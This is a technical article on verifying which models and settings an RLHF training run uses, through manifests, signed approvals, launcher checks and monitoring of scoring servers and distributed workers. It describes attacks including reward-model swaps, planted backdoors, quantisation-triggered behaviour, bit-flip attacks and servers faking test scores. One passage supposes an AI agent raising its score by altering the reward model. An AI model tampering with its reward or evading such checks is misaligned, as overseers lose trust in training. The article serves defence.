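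IBM's instructions show that it signs at least some Granite models. The general statements from IBM and NVIDIA do not establish whether any published reward model is signed. NVIDIA's broader claim would cover any reward models it publishes in the NGC catalogue, but a copy on another hub may lack the signature file.

A team can still use an unsigned reward model by pinning a commit, testing the model and signing the full set of files itself. Later runs can check that signature. It shows that the team approved those files, but not who made the model or whether anyone tampered with it before the download.

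## How can a run refuse to start with the wrong models?

Hashes and signatures apply to one model at a time, but an RLHF run needs the right combination of models and settings. A team can record that combination in a run manifest. A launcher, a small program that runs before the training code, then compares the manifest with the files and starts training only if everything matches.

### An example manifest

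Suppose a team wants to train an 8-billion-parameter base policy with RLOO. The reference policy should be identical to the base policy, and the reward model is a separate model of the same size. At two bytes per parameter, each model takes up 16 GB. The manifest's entries for the three roles could look like this, with invented hashes cut to six characters:

| | Base policy | Reference policy | Reward model |
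|---|---|---|---|
| Model hash | 9c41e7 | 9c41e7 (must equal base) | 52d80b |
| Expected signer | fine-tuning team | fine-tuning team | reward team |
| File format | safetensors, no custom code | safetensors, no custom code | safetensors, no custom code |
| Code version | trainer, commit 31ac9d | trainer, commit 31ac9d | reward code, commit 7be20f |
| Approval | no. 118 | no. 119 | no. 123 |

The manifest also needs the settings that apply to the whole run:

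| Setting | Approved value |
|---|---|
| β | 0.05 |
| Sign of the reward | a higher score means a better answer |
| Scale of the reward | raw score divided by 4 |
| Training prompts | hash c3f915 |
| Test answers for start-up | hash 08de62 |

These settings cover faults that the model hashes would not detect. In 2019, a sign error reversed OpenAI's reward. Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor by adding 200 prompts, which would have changed the hash of the training prompts.

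Code versions matter because an unchanged model can behave differently when a library changes. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a tool that records the versions of relevant software packages when it saves a model and compares them with the installed versions before loading it. In one test, the tool reported an upgrade of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, from 1.5.1 to 1.5.2 and ignored changes to six unrelated packages. It tracks nine packages, but not PyTorch or TRL, so an RLHF team would have to extend it.

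*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes also recording random seeds, the processor type and its driver versions. This record describes how a finished model was made, but a manifest written before the run could supply much of that information.

### The start-up check

The launcher first verifies the signature on the manifest, because every later step relies on the manifest's contents. The launcher's own settings determine whose signature it accepts. An old manifest still has a valid signature, so the request to start the run should include the hash of the manifest the team means to use.

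Next, the launcher fetches each model by its hash. If the storage system only supports names, the launcher fetches a pinned commit and computes the hash as the files arrive. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) measured how much time hashing adds. Hashing a 14 GB or 140 GB model during the download added less than 0.1%. Hashing after the download added 7% for the 14 GB model and 53% for the 140 GB model, which didn't fit in the machine's memory and had to be read from disk again.

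The launcher then confirms that the expected team signed each model and that every file matches its recorded hash. Dhekne compares the file's size first, since a wrong size makes hashing unnecessary. The check must happen before the files are loaded, because some formats, including Python's pickle, can run code during loading. In the example, the launcher rejects any pickle file because the manifest allows only safetensors.

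The launcher then looks up the three approvals and confirms that each one covers the model being loaded for that role. It also compares the hashes of the base policy and the reference policy, which should both be 9c41e7. A team that deliberately uses a different reference policy would remove the "must equal base" condition and approve that model separately. If the training library creates the reference policy itself, the launcher has no second file to compare, so it should confirm that the library's settings don't point to another model or switch off an adapter that belongs to the base policy.

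The training code must load the copy that the launcher verified. If the launcher verifies a local directory but passes the model's public name to the library, the library may download the model again and get different files. The launcher should therefore pass the path of the verified directory and block access to the public hub. Making that directory read-only helps prevent changes between verification and loading.

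Before the first training step, the launcher can check the sign and scale of the reward by scoring two stored answers and comparing the results with the expected rewards. Suppose the approved reward model gives the good answer a raw score of 6 and the bad one −2, and the code should divide scores by 4. The rewards should then be 1.5 and −0.5. Rewards of 6 and −2 would mean the code had skipped the division, and −1.5 and 0.5 would mean it had reversed the sign. A scoring layer filled with random numbers would almost certainly give other values. The comparison needs a small tolerance for rounding.

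Finally, the launcher logs the manifest's hash, the hashes it computed, the signers, the approvals and the result. It should log refusals too, because repeated failures on one model may be the first sign of tampering.

### What counts as a failure

If a launcher carries on after an error, an attacker who controls the storage can defeat it by deleting the signature file. Kliukovkin's design, written for servers that answer users' requests, therefore blocks start-up if the signature is missing or the verifier crashes or cannot reach a service it needs. It also has a mode that only issues warnings, for teams still moving to the new system, but Kliukovkin says this mode does not guarantee integrity.

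With a strict check, anyone who can damage a file can stop the run from starting, and so can a fault in the verification service. Kliukovkin accepts this risk for servers, even though a refusal can interrupt a service that people are using. The risk is easier to justify in training, because a run can usually wait an hour while somebody investigates.

Tan and colleagues propose three outcomes instead of two: allow a model, block it, or quarantine it until a person has reviewed the missing evidence. Quarantine suits an unsigned model just downloaded from a public hub. It makes less difference when a run is about to start, because the run has to wait whether the model is blocked or quarantined. Their paper presents a position and a plan for testing it, but no measurements yet.

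### Why the approval has to include the role

Suppose the reward team also maintains a classifier that scores how harmful an answer is and that other teams use to filter data. Like a reward model, the classifier takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, and the reward team signs both with the same account. An engineer preparing the manifest copies the classifier's hash into the reward model's entry by mistake.

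The launcher fetches the classifier. Its files match the hash in the manifest, and the signature is valid and comes from the expected team. A plain hash check would let the run start, and training would push the policy towards the most harmful answers.

The launcher would stop this run because approval no. 123 covers only model 52d80b. If the engineer had also copied the classifier's approval number, the hash would match the approval, but the launcher would still stop because the approved role would be "data filter".

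Because one account can sign many models, Kliukovkin proposes checking each model's name and version as well as its signer. That may be enough for a server that loads one model. An RLHF run uses models in several roles, so the check also has to establish which role each model may fill.

An approval can be an attestation, a signed statement that contains the model's hash and role. Because each statement includes a hash, nobody can reuse it for a different file. Tan and colleagues suggest in-toto, a standard format, for statements about models. Their list of claims for a released model covers its identity, file format, embedded code, scan results, test results and the permissions it needs, but not its role in training, which an RLHF team would have to add.

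The approval can also include conditions. Approval no. 123 might require that higher scores mean better answers and that the code divides the scores by 4. The launcher could then stop a run whose manifest lists the right reward model but the wrong scale.

Teams also need a way to withdraw an approval. For example, a team that had approved Skywork's older reward model could withdraw the approval after learning of the overlap with RewardBench, and the launcher would then block new runs that use the model.

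### Who should be able to change what

The launcher computes the hash of the reward model file it receives and compares it with the hash recorded for the approved model. If the two differ, the launcher stops the run. This check catches a substituted model unless the attacker can also replace the recorded hash with the substitute's hash.

The expected hashes must therefore be stored where people with write access to the models cannot edit them. Signing the manifest also helps, provided the attacker cannot use the signing key. Dhekne's tool can protect its records with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to create a code and to check it, so any training machine that can check a record can also forge one. In Dhekne's tests, the tool accepted both a record forged with the key and a replayed old record, as expected. Public-key signatures prevent the training machines from forging records, because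 those machines need only the public key.

The example team could divide the work as follows:

| Part | Who can change it | What an attacker with only this access could do |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy files | fine-tuning team | stop the run, because the hash no longer matches |
| Reward model files | reward team | stop the run, because the hash no longer matches |
| Approvals | two people acting together | nothing with one person's account |
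| Run manifest | the engineer who plans the run, with a second person's signature | nothing with one person's account |
| Launcher and its list of trusted signers | infrastructure team | switch off the check |

The reward model needs separate write permissions because the people training the policy often judge their progress by the reward. Otherwise, an engineer under pressure for better results, or an AI agent told to raise the score, could raise the reward by changing the reward model.

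Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person authorise changes to datasets and the deployment of new models. They also want somebody independent to verify that the deployed model matches the authorised one. Requiring more than one approver also makes sense for models entering an RLHF run, where a single insider could otherwise approve a substitute. At least one approver should come from outside the team that made the model, since teammates may share a blind spot or answer to the same manager.

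The launcher remains the weak point. Dhekne assumes that nobody has tampered with the verifying software, and Kliukovkin assumes that nobody has tampered with the settings that contain the expected hash. Keeping the launcher separate from the training library gives some protection against a malicious library, which could otherwise report a successful check that it never performed. Such a library could still ignore the verified files and load other models, so the training job should have access only to the verified ones.

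### What the training libraries support

Pinning a version is the best-supported part of the check. TRL loads its models through the library described in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, so the `revision` setting is available. However, the setting is awkward to use in TRL's GRPO trainer because the trainer applies one set of loading options, `model_init_kwargs`, to both the policy and any reward model specified by name. If the two models come from different repositories, the same commit identifier cannot be right for both.

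Users can avoid this by loading each model themselves with its own `revision` and passing the loaded models to the trainer, or by downloading pinned copies and giving the trainer local paths. Local copies are safer because Hugging Face's documentation does not mention a revision for the tokenizers that the trainer loads automatically. Without local copies, a run could combine pinned weights with whatever tokenizer is on the main branch that day.

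Another setting, `trust_remote_code`, controls whether the software runs Python files that come with a model. The example in verl's *Config Explanation* sets it to false. It also uses a single path for the trained policy, the copy that generates text, and the reference policy, so a typo can't make the three differ.

NeMo RL, NVIDIA's training library, has separate settings for the reward model and its tokenizer. The example in *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* uses the same path for both, but the page describes no check that they match. A launcher that verifies one directory and fills in both settings with its path would prevent a mismatch.

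Built-in checks of hashes or signatures are harder to find. TRL's full list of GRPO options includes none, NVIDIA's page on reward models and the OpenRLHF guide to reinforcement learning don't describe any, and the model settings in verl's example have no field for a hash. Other parts of these libraries may offer such checks, but a team should plan to verify the files itself before calling the library. This includes NVIDIA's signed models, because a signature only helps if someone checks it.

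OpenRLHF's scoring server needs its own check because the trainer never reads the reward model's files. In OpenRLHF's example, the server's start command also includes the option that normalises the scores, so the server affects the scale of the reward too. The trainer then limits rewards to between −10 and 10 by default. Suppose two answers have raw scores of 12 and 16, which become 3 and 4 when divided by 4. If the server doesn't divide them, the trainer cuts both scores to 10 and the difference disappears. The run manifest should therefore include the server's settings and this limit.

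Teams that train on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, can use Sigstore's model validation operator, which adds a signature check to the start of selected jobs. Kliukovkin points out that the operator cannot require a specific hash, so it would accept an older model signed by the same team. Kliukovkin's proposal supports both signature and hash checks, but it is for KServe, a system that runs finished models, and was still under review in July 2026.

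### Is access control enough for in-house storage?

A company that keeps its models in its own storage could argue that it doesn't need any of this. If only a few trusted people can write to the reward model's directory, nobody else can swap the file. The check would add work and another way for runs to fail. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of the controls they recommend slow developers down, and that this discourages companies from adopting them.

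Access control stops outsiders and most colleagues from changing a model, but it doesn't prevent mistakes by people who are allowed to write, such as an engineer who saves July's reward model over June's. It also fails against an insider, an intruder with a stolen password or an AI agent with legitimate access. A hash check catches all of these changes unless whoever made them can also change the expected hash. A company therefore needs both, because the hash check depends on access control to protect the manifest and the launcher.

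The check takes little computing time. Dhekne measured a hashing time of about 3.3 seconds per GiB (roughly 1.07 GB). At that rate, hashing the two different models in the example would take about 100 seconds. Hugging Face's example GRPO run, which trains a model of only half a billion parameters, takes about a day on eight GPUs. Even if all the GPUs sat idle during the check, 100 seconds would be about 0.12% of such a run. The check would save computing time overall if it stopped more than about one wasted run in every 860 runs. At a hashing speed of 2 GB per second, the threshold would be one in 5,400. An 8-billion-parameter model would probably need a longer or larger run, so the check would use an even smaller share of the run's computing time.

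Nobody knows how often runs load the wrong model, so nobody can say whether a particular company would reach that rate. The calculation also leaves out the largest possible harm, which is releasing a model that learned from the wrong reward.

The stronger part of the objection is that approvals take people's time. If two people each spend half an hour on an approval, ten new models a month take ten working hours. Each approval covers every later run that uses the model in that role, so a team that reuses its models spends little time per run. A research group that trains a new reward model every day would spend far more.

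Such a group could run the automatic hash check on every experiment and require two-person approval only for runs whose results might reach users. But a promising experiment can turn into a product, and the team would then have to either approve its models afterwards, using the hashes in the launcher's log, or repeat the run with approved models.

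## What keeps the check valid after the run has started?

The launcher hashes the reward model's files on disk, but the scores come from a copy of the weights in GPU memory, and days may pass between the check and the last score. Security engineers call an attack in this interval a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. Spoczynski and Melara point out that current signing tools allow this attack because they verify a model on the CPU and then move it to the GPU that runs it. Somebody who controls the machine could alter the weights during the transfer.

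Most differences between the checked file and the model in use have ordinary causes. Software rearranges or compresses the weights, some methods replace the reference policy, and jobs crash and restart. A frozen reward model should keep the same values throughout a run, so a later hash can be compared with the first. The trained policy changes at every step, so a team can't approve its hash for step 500 in advance and can only record which version each new one came from.

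### Conversion to another layout

Training software splits a large model across many GPUs, and the program that generates answers may split it differently. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 106-billion-parameter model when the trainer and the generation program, vLLM, arrange some layers differently. The software converts these layers while it sends each new version of the policy. *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) presents a transfer system that handles several such arrangements. Rearranging the weights changes the order of the bytes but not the values, so the copy in memory no longer matches the file's hash.

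Two machines that store the same model differently can still compare hashes if both hash the weights in the same order and format. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes PULSESync, a system that does this when sending new policy weights from a trainer to remote workers. PULSESync writes the weights in a fixed order, each in the same 16-bit format, and computes a SHA-256 hash of the result.

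The hashing rule has to specify the number format. Trainers commonly keep the policy's weights in 32 bits and round them to 16 bits to generate answers. In the usual 16-bit format, BF16, neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart, so rounding normally erases an update of 0.000003. In the PULSESync experiments, about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next. The log should contain the hash of the rounded copy, because that copy generates the answers.

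### Quantised copies

Quantisation changes the values of a model's weights by storing each one in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. This saves memory and can speed up generation. In the common GGUF format, each weight becomes a small whole number, which the software multiplies by a scale shared by a group of weights. A team might quantise the copy of the policy that generates answers, or a large reward model on a separate server.

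The original model's signature does not cover a quantised copy. A new signature from whoever made the copy shows who made it, but not that it came from the approved weights. The most direct test is to repeat the quantisation and check whether the result matches the copy byte for byte.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether outsiders could do this for public models. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two that contained no GGUF weights. Their protocol required the original weights, the version of the quantising software, any calibration file, and a record of how the software was compiled. None of the remaining 198 repositories met it, partly because the GGUF format has no field for the compiler or its settings. For 148 of them, the weights and calibration data were available but the record of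 the software was missing.

A trial on four of the repositories gave a more encouraging result. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate two files from each. With only the information in the model's description, they matched one file out of eight. They then supplied two missing details:

- the number format for each layer, because the publisher had kept some layers more precise than the file's label implied;
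- a compiler setting that determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it computes a · b + c.

With these, seven of the eight files matched on an x86 processor and five matched on an Arm processor. The file that failed on both came from an older version of the software, which adapts to the machine that compiles it.

The calibration file, which records how much each weight matters on some sample text, was harder to recreate. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, and none of its 186 entries matched exactly, although the typical difference was only about 0.005%. Using the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. A team therefore has to keep the original file and record its hash.

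Accepting files that almost match would be risky. Differences between honest conversions could hide changes to about 0.2% of the weights if an attacker spread small edits evenly. Liu and Tsai also made a targeted edit that led the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The edit was too small for their statistical tests to detect, but an exact comparison would have caught it. Switching off the combined rounding made the tested conversions identical on both kinds of processor and raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only from 10.744 to 10.750.

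### Binding the copy to its source

The study covers files for running finished models, all converted on CPUs. RLHF software often uses other formats, and Liu and Tsai did not test GPU quantisation methods. The figure of 0 out of 198 therefore does not apply to training runs. An RLHF team also controls its own conversions, so it can record the settings that the public repositories leave out.

The lesson that does transfer is to sign the converted copy together with a record of its source. For the reward model in the example manifest, the record could look like this, again with invented hashes:

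| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Source model | 52d80b |
| Converted model | d4a19c |
| Method | 4-bit weights, with the format listed for each layer |
| Calibration file | hash 6be075 |
| Software | version, compiler, rounding setting, processor type |
| Tokenizer and chat template | same hashes as in the source |
| Signed by | conversion job |

The launcher can then accept d4a19c as a reward model because a signed record links it to 52d80b. A compromised conversion job could sign a false record, so a second machine should occasionally repeat the conversion and compare the hashes.

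The converted copy also needs its own tests, since it gives slightly different scores and even small score errors matter when β is low. Liu and Tsai note that someone can prepare the original weights so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantisation. Even a perfect record would miss this attack, because a correct conversion would reproduce it.

### When the generation copy drifts from the trainer

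A difference between the trained policy and the copy that generates its answers affects what the policy learns. According to *Gumbel Substitution* (2026), when the trainer learns from another model's tokens, part of each update works like supervised fine-tuning on that model's answers. The paper also reports that GRPO collapsed without a correction when the machines generating answers used mixed hardware and number formats. So a wrong generation copy could shift the policy toward that copy's behavior, even with the right reward model and reference policy.

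The standard corrections may hide the mistake. OpenRLHF can divide each token's probability under the trainer by its probability under the generation copy. By default, it limits this ratio to between 0.5 and 5. If a token's probability is 0.2 under the trainer and 0.02 under the generation copy, the ratio is 10, so OpenRLHF reduces it to 5. Another option ignores the token. Either way, the run continues. A team could log how often the ratio falls outside the limits, and compare the two copies' hashes if that happens much more often after a weight update.

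### References and reward models that change

Some runs change the reference policy on purpose, for example with the blending option in Hugging Face's trainers. The changelog on the *GRPO* manual page for ms-swift, another training library, lists a similar option from May 2025. Other teams may reset the reference to a copy of the trained policy.

The approved hash 9c41e7 then no longer applies, so the team should treat every change as a new version and log the hashes of the models it came from, its parents. Suppose the example run uses Hugging Face's default blend, and the team later retrains the reward model:

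| When | New version | Hash | Parents | How the team made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | reference 0 | 9c41e7 | none | approved file |
| Step 512 | reference 1 | b83e10 | 9c41e7 and policy 4fd2a6 | 0.4 × old reference + 0.6 × policy |
| Step 1,024 | reference 2 | 17c9f5 | b83e10 and policy e60b38 | same blend |
| After the run | reward model v4 | 2ad74e | 52d80b | further training on comparisons with hash c91e57 |

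Each entry should also contain the hash of the previous entry. Anyone who changes the entry for step 512 then breaks the link from step 1,024, unless they also rewrite every later entry. Signing the entries, or copying the latest hash to a separate system, prevents them from hiding the change that way.

A reset is easy to verify because the new reference must have the same hash as the policy it copies. To verify a blend, the team has to keep both parents and repeat the calculation with the same number format and rounding. The team can't approve b83e10 in advance, so it has to approve a rule instead, such as "references made from 9c41e7 by this blend, every 512 steps".

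Changing the reference also makes the KL curve less informative. The curve drops after each blend because the new reference is closer to the trained policy. The policy can therefore move far from the approved model while each measured distance stays small. The team can track the total movement by keeping the original reference and occasionally measuring the KL divergence from it.

In iterated RLHF, a team collects comparisons of the latest policy's answers, retrains the reward model on them and starts another round. If the team freezes the reward model during each round, it can treat the next round as a new run with its own manifest and approval. Some teams may start the new reward model from a fine-tuned policy instead of the old reward model, in which case the log should list that policy as the parent.

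Unlike making a blend, retraining a reward model takes a lot of compute to repeat and may not give identical weights. The hashes of the parent model and the comparisons show what went into the new model, but someone still has to test the new model before the next round.

Settings can also change during a run. OpenRLHF can adjust β automatically to keep the KL divergence near a target, and it can normalise rewards with a running average and spread. The approved β of 0.05 is then only a starting value, and the same answer can receive different rewards at different points in the run even if the reward model hasn't changed. A complete log therefore needs β and the normalisation values used at each step.

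### Scoring servers

If a scoring server crashes and restarts with an older model, it still returns scores, so the run continues. Generation servers have the same weakness, since the trainer's settings in ms-swift's example contain only the server's address and port.

Teams can check such a server in several ways:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The server reports the hash of its model | a restart with the wrong model | a server that reports the approved hash regardless of the model it loaded |
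| The trainer sends stored test answers | a wrong model, sign or scale that changes those scores | a fault that affects only other answers |
| The server's hardware signs a statement of what it loaded | an operator who substitutes the model or the software | anything the statement does not cover |

The easiest method is for the server to compute a hash of the model when it loads and include it in every reply. If the trainer stops when the hash changes, this catches most honest mistakes. It offers little protection against a dishonest operator, who can change the reporting code.

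Scoring test answers checks what the server does rather than what it reports. The launcher already scores two stored answers at the start of the run, and the trainer can repeat the test every hour. The trainer should request raw scores, because a running normalisation would change the rewards even if the model stayed the same. But someone who knows the test answers can return the right scores for those and wrong ones for the rest.

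A random sample of real answers is harder to recognise as a test. The team can send copies of these answers to a second, trusted server and compare the scores. If the first server scores 1% of answers wrongly, a random sample of 500 has about a 1 in 150 chance of including none of them. The second server needs its own copy of the reward model but scores far fewer answers than the first.

Hardware-backed attestation is the strongest of these checks against a dishonest operator. A protected part of the processor measures the software and the model, then signs the result with a key that the operator cannot read. The trainer should include a new random number in each request, and the signed reply should contain it, so that the server cannot resend an old reply.

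This method needs suitable hardware, and the protection has to extend to the GPU. Spoczynski and Melara's design would use Intel's TDX Connect for this, but they list hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as future capabilities. For a scoring server inside the same company, a reported hash and regular test scores are a more realistic start.

### Resuming after a crash

Long runs save checkpoints so they can continue after a failure. A checkpoint usually contains only the models that training changes. The directory listing in verl's *Using Checkpoints to Support Fault Tolerance Training* has folders for the trained policy and the value model but none for the reference policy or the reward model. OpenRLHF's *Checkpointing* lists model weights, the optimiser's state and the position in the dataset, plus an optional copy of the model in Hugging Face's format. It does not mention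 a reference policy or reward model either.

A resumed run therefore has to load those two models from somewhere else, normally the paths in its settings. If someone has replaced the reward model in the meantime, the run will use a different reward model after the restart than before it. The launcher has to repeat its full check at every restart, using the manifest from the original start.

The reference policy can also be wrong when no file has changed. Suppose an engineer restarts a crashed run by entering the checkpoint as the model to train. A library that copies the reference from that model will use the half-trained policy as the reference, and the KL divergence will restart at zero. A drop from 8 before the crash to zero is a clear warning. A run that updates its reference during training has the opposite problem. It has to save the current reference in its checkpoints, because reloading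 the original file undoes the updates.

An adapter checkpoint also depends on the base weights, which are stored separately. For a model with 27 billion parameters, verl's option to save only the adapter reduces a checkpoint from about 54 GiB to 150 MiB by leaving out the base weights. verl checks for unexpected layers when it loads the adapter. The documentation doesn't mention a check that the base weights are the ones the adapter was trained with, so a different model with the same layers might load without an error.

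If an OpenRLHF run is set to resume but the directory contains no valid checkpoint, training starts from the beginning. This lets the same script start and restart a run, but it can also hide a damaged checkpoint. An engineer who expects to resume from step 5,000 could start from step 0 instead. The launcher should be given the expected step and stop if that checkpoint is missing.

Checkpoints need hashes too. One of verl's two checkpoint formats includes a manifest that lists each part's location and format, but the published example contains no hashes. A team can add them with a function that verl runs after each save. In verl's asynchronous mode, that function may run while other processes are still writing files, so it must wait until the save is complete before hashing anything. The next run can then verify the checkpoint and log its hash as the parent of everything produced from it.

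### Generation on other people's computers

The hardest case is a run that sends its policy to computers the developers do not control. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 run in which the AI company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model on its own machines while volunteers around the world generated the answers. Generation took about 4.5 times as much computation as training, which made outside help valuable.

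Each new version of the policy was 62 GB and took an average of 14 minutes to reach the volunteers' machines, or workers, through a network of relay servers. Each worker downloaded the file in pieces, put them together, computed the file's SHA-256 hash and compared it with the hash from the training machines. If the hashes differed, the worker discarded the file and waited for the next version, since the current one would probably be out of date before a second download finished.

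The expected hash travelled through the same relay servers as the weights. An intruder who controlled a relay could have replaced both, so the design relied on Prime Intellect's control of the relays. A signature from the trainer would remove that weakness.

The hash protects an honest worker from a damaged download, but a dishonest worker can skip the check or use a smaller model to save money. To detect this, Prime Intellect used TOPLOC, a method for proving which model produced an answer. While the model writes, the worker records a compact summary of the model's internal state after every 32 tokens. A trusted machine with the right weights then processes the finished answer and compares the internal state it computes with the summaries. This can be up to 100 times as fast as generating the answer, because the machine can process all the tokens at once.

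*TOPLOC* reports that the method caught every changed model, prompt and number format in its tests and raised no false alarms. Each proof takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 81 KB for a 10,000-token answer. In INTELLECT-2, producing the proofs slowed generation by about 1%.

A worker could cheat by generating the answer with a small model and then running the finished text through the correct model to produce a valid proof. The correct model would assign a low probability to many of those tokens, so the validators also checked for an unusual number of low-probability tokens. If an answer file failed, the system rejected it, penalised the worker and removed that worker from the run.

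The validators checked a random selection of files. If they checked 10%, a worker who cheated on 20 files would have a 12% chance of escaping notice. The risk of being caught may be enough to discourage people who cheat for money, but an attacker who only needs to plant a few answers is more likely to go unnoticed.

TOPLOC also doesn't protect the rewards. Workers themselves ran the code in the answers, and Jaghouar and colleagues describe only one check on the rewards they reported, which was whether the values fell within set limits. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, so a worker who reported 1 for a failed program would have stayed within the limits.

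INTELLECT-3, a later system, ran on up to 512 data-centre GPUs instead of volunteers' machines. It replaced the policy while answers were still being generated, so several versions could contribute to one answer, and it discarded answers that involved too many versions. Senghaas and colleagues don't mention a hash comparison in their account of these updates. To trace an answer in such a run, the log would need to show which version generated each token. Prime Intellect continued to use TOPLOC for a project in which outside contributors generated training data, and says more than 1,250 GPUs joined the project in three days.

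PULSESync is closer to INTELLECT-2 but fixes its unsigned hash. It runs in grail, a training system whose workers are spread across the internet. Few of the rounded weights change at each step, so the trainer sends only the new values, about 108 MB instead of 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. The trainer signs a manifest of the files. Each update names the previous version and gives the expected hash of the complete model after the update. If a worker's hash doesn't match, the worker goes back to the last full copy and reapplies the updates.

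A normal update takes about 3.9 seconds, including 0.8 seconds for the hash. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports that every transfer in its experiments passed. That shows the method is reliable under normal conditions, but the experiments did not test tampering by an attacker. Like INTELLECT-2, grail separately checks the model's internal state to catch dishonest workers.

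### Faults in memory

Weights can also change after they reach the GPU, because a hardware fault can flip a bit. The effect depends on which bit flips. In BF16, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.01 changes it by about 0.00006. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into roughly 3 × 10³⁶, which would probably wreck the model's output and be easy to notice. Changes between these sizes are more likely to alter scores without stopping the run.

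Large runs encounter such faults. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. Meta attributed 72 of them to faults in the GPUs' main memory and six to silent data corruption, in which hardware produces wrong results without reporting an error. These figures come from pretraining and include only detected faults.

Attackers can also cause bit flips. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that repeatedly accessing certain parts of an NVIDIA A6000's memory can flip bits in neighbouring parts. A single flip reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. The attacker has to run code on the same GPU, which is more likely on shared cloud machines than on a company's own training cluster. The experiment made models fail outright, whereas steering a reward model towards particular answers would require more precise control.

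Error-correcting memory repairs most single-bit faults and is the simplest defence. For frozen models, the team can also hash the weights in GPU memory at regular intervals. If the reward model passes at 14:00 and fails at 15:00, every score from that hour is suspect, so the team should reload the model and resume from the last checkpoint before 14:00. The trained policy has no fixed hash to match, but if several GPUs hold copies of the same version, their hashes should agree, and a copy that differs is probably faulty.

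## What do general supply-chain standards ask for, and do they cover RLHF?

Most supply-chain standards concern software that one organisation supplies to another. A reward model or reference policy usually stays inside the company that trained it, and the product customers receive contains neither. Several standards would still help a team notice an altered file, but few call for evidence that the right model was used in each role in a training run.

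### What NIST recommends for reward models

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a general set of practices for writing secure software. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, extended it to AI models. This document, numbered SP 800-218A, mentions reward models by name. These are its most relevant recommendations, with the priority NIST gives to the task each one belongs to:

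| Clause | Priority | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| PS.1.1.R1 | High | Keep reward models in protected storage, along with weights, pipelines and other model elements |
| PS.1.1.R3 | High | Store reward models separately from AI models and data |
| PS.1.3.R2 and R4 | High | Monitor the integrity of weights continuously, and add protections such as hashes, signatures and multi-party authorisation in proportion to the risk |
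| PS.3.2.R1 | Medium | Track the provenance of a model, its components and its derivatives, including the training libraries and pipelines |
| PW.4.4.R1 | High | Verify the integrity, provenance and security of acquired components, including reward models and adaptation layers, before using them |
| RV.2.2.R2 | High | Set criteria for when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version and its components |

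Booth and colleagues don't explain why reward models need separate storage, but separate storage makes it easier to give the reward team and the policy team different write permissions. It does not prevent mistakes by the reward team, such as overwriting June's reward model with July's.

PW.4.4.R1 comes closest to a start-up check. A team that downloads a public reward model would have to check where it came from and whether anyone had altered it, then test it for malicious content. The clause also covers "adaptation layers", which presumably include adapters such as LoRA. But it applies only to components from outside, so a team that trains its reward model in-house has to rely mainly on PS.1.3, which recommends monitoring and hashes but doesn't specify when to compare the hashes or what to compare them with.

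That leaves room for a weak implementation. Another clause, PO.5.1.R4, recommends continuously monitoring the model registry, the company's catalogue of its models, for changes. A team could reasonably say it follows the guidance if it only logs those changes, but it would then record that an authorised engineer updated "reward-v3" and raise no alarm. Another team could make the same claim while comparing the file with its approved hash before every run, which would stop the swap.

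None of these clauses mentions the reference policy, but PS.1.1.R1 would cover it under "any other AI model elements" that need protection. A bigger gap is that the clauses don't address the role each model plays. Under PS.3.1.R3, a team should keep documentation of the entire training process, and a thorough team could list the roles there. But the documentation task has a low priority, and records written after a run would not stop a harmfulness classifier from being used as the reward model.

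The rollback clause is useful once a team finds a fault, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. If the fault is in a reward model, the team has to return to the previous version and also find every policy trained against the faulty one, which requires the provenance records in PS.3.2.

Booth and colleagues acknowledge that version tracking is harder for models than for source code, because the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning. They recommend that organisations document whatever their secure practices don't cover. For example, an RLHF team might list a scoring server run by another department or a reward model whose training data it no longer has.

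### How firm is this guidance?

Private companies can choose whether to follow SP 800-218A. Booth and colleagues call it a starting point and "not a checklist", and expect organisations to adapt or omit recommendations according to risk. NIST wrote it in response to Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but NIST still listed the document as final in March 2026.

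NIST has since started three related projects, none of which had produced a final text on reward models by autumn 2026:

- **A revised SSDF.** NIST published a draft, Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, and took comments until 30 January 2026. The draft adds practices for continual improvement and for reliable software updates. It covers software in general. In April 2026 it was still the latest item on the project page, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework*.
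- **Control overlays.** SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies have to apply to their systems. An overlay adapts those controls to a particular technology. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a proposed overlay for AI developers would map the controls to the artefacts and practices in SP 800-218A.
- **A cybersecurity profile for AI.** This applies NIST's broader Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* lists its status as "Reviewing Comments", after online working sessions in April and May 2026.

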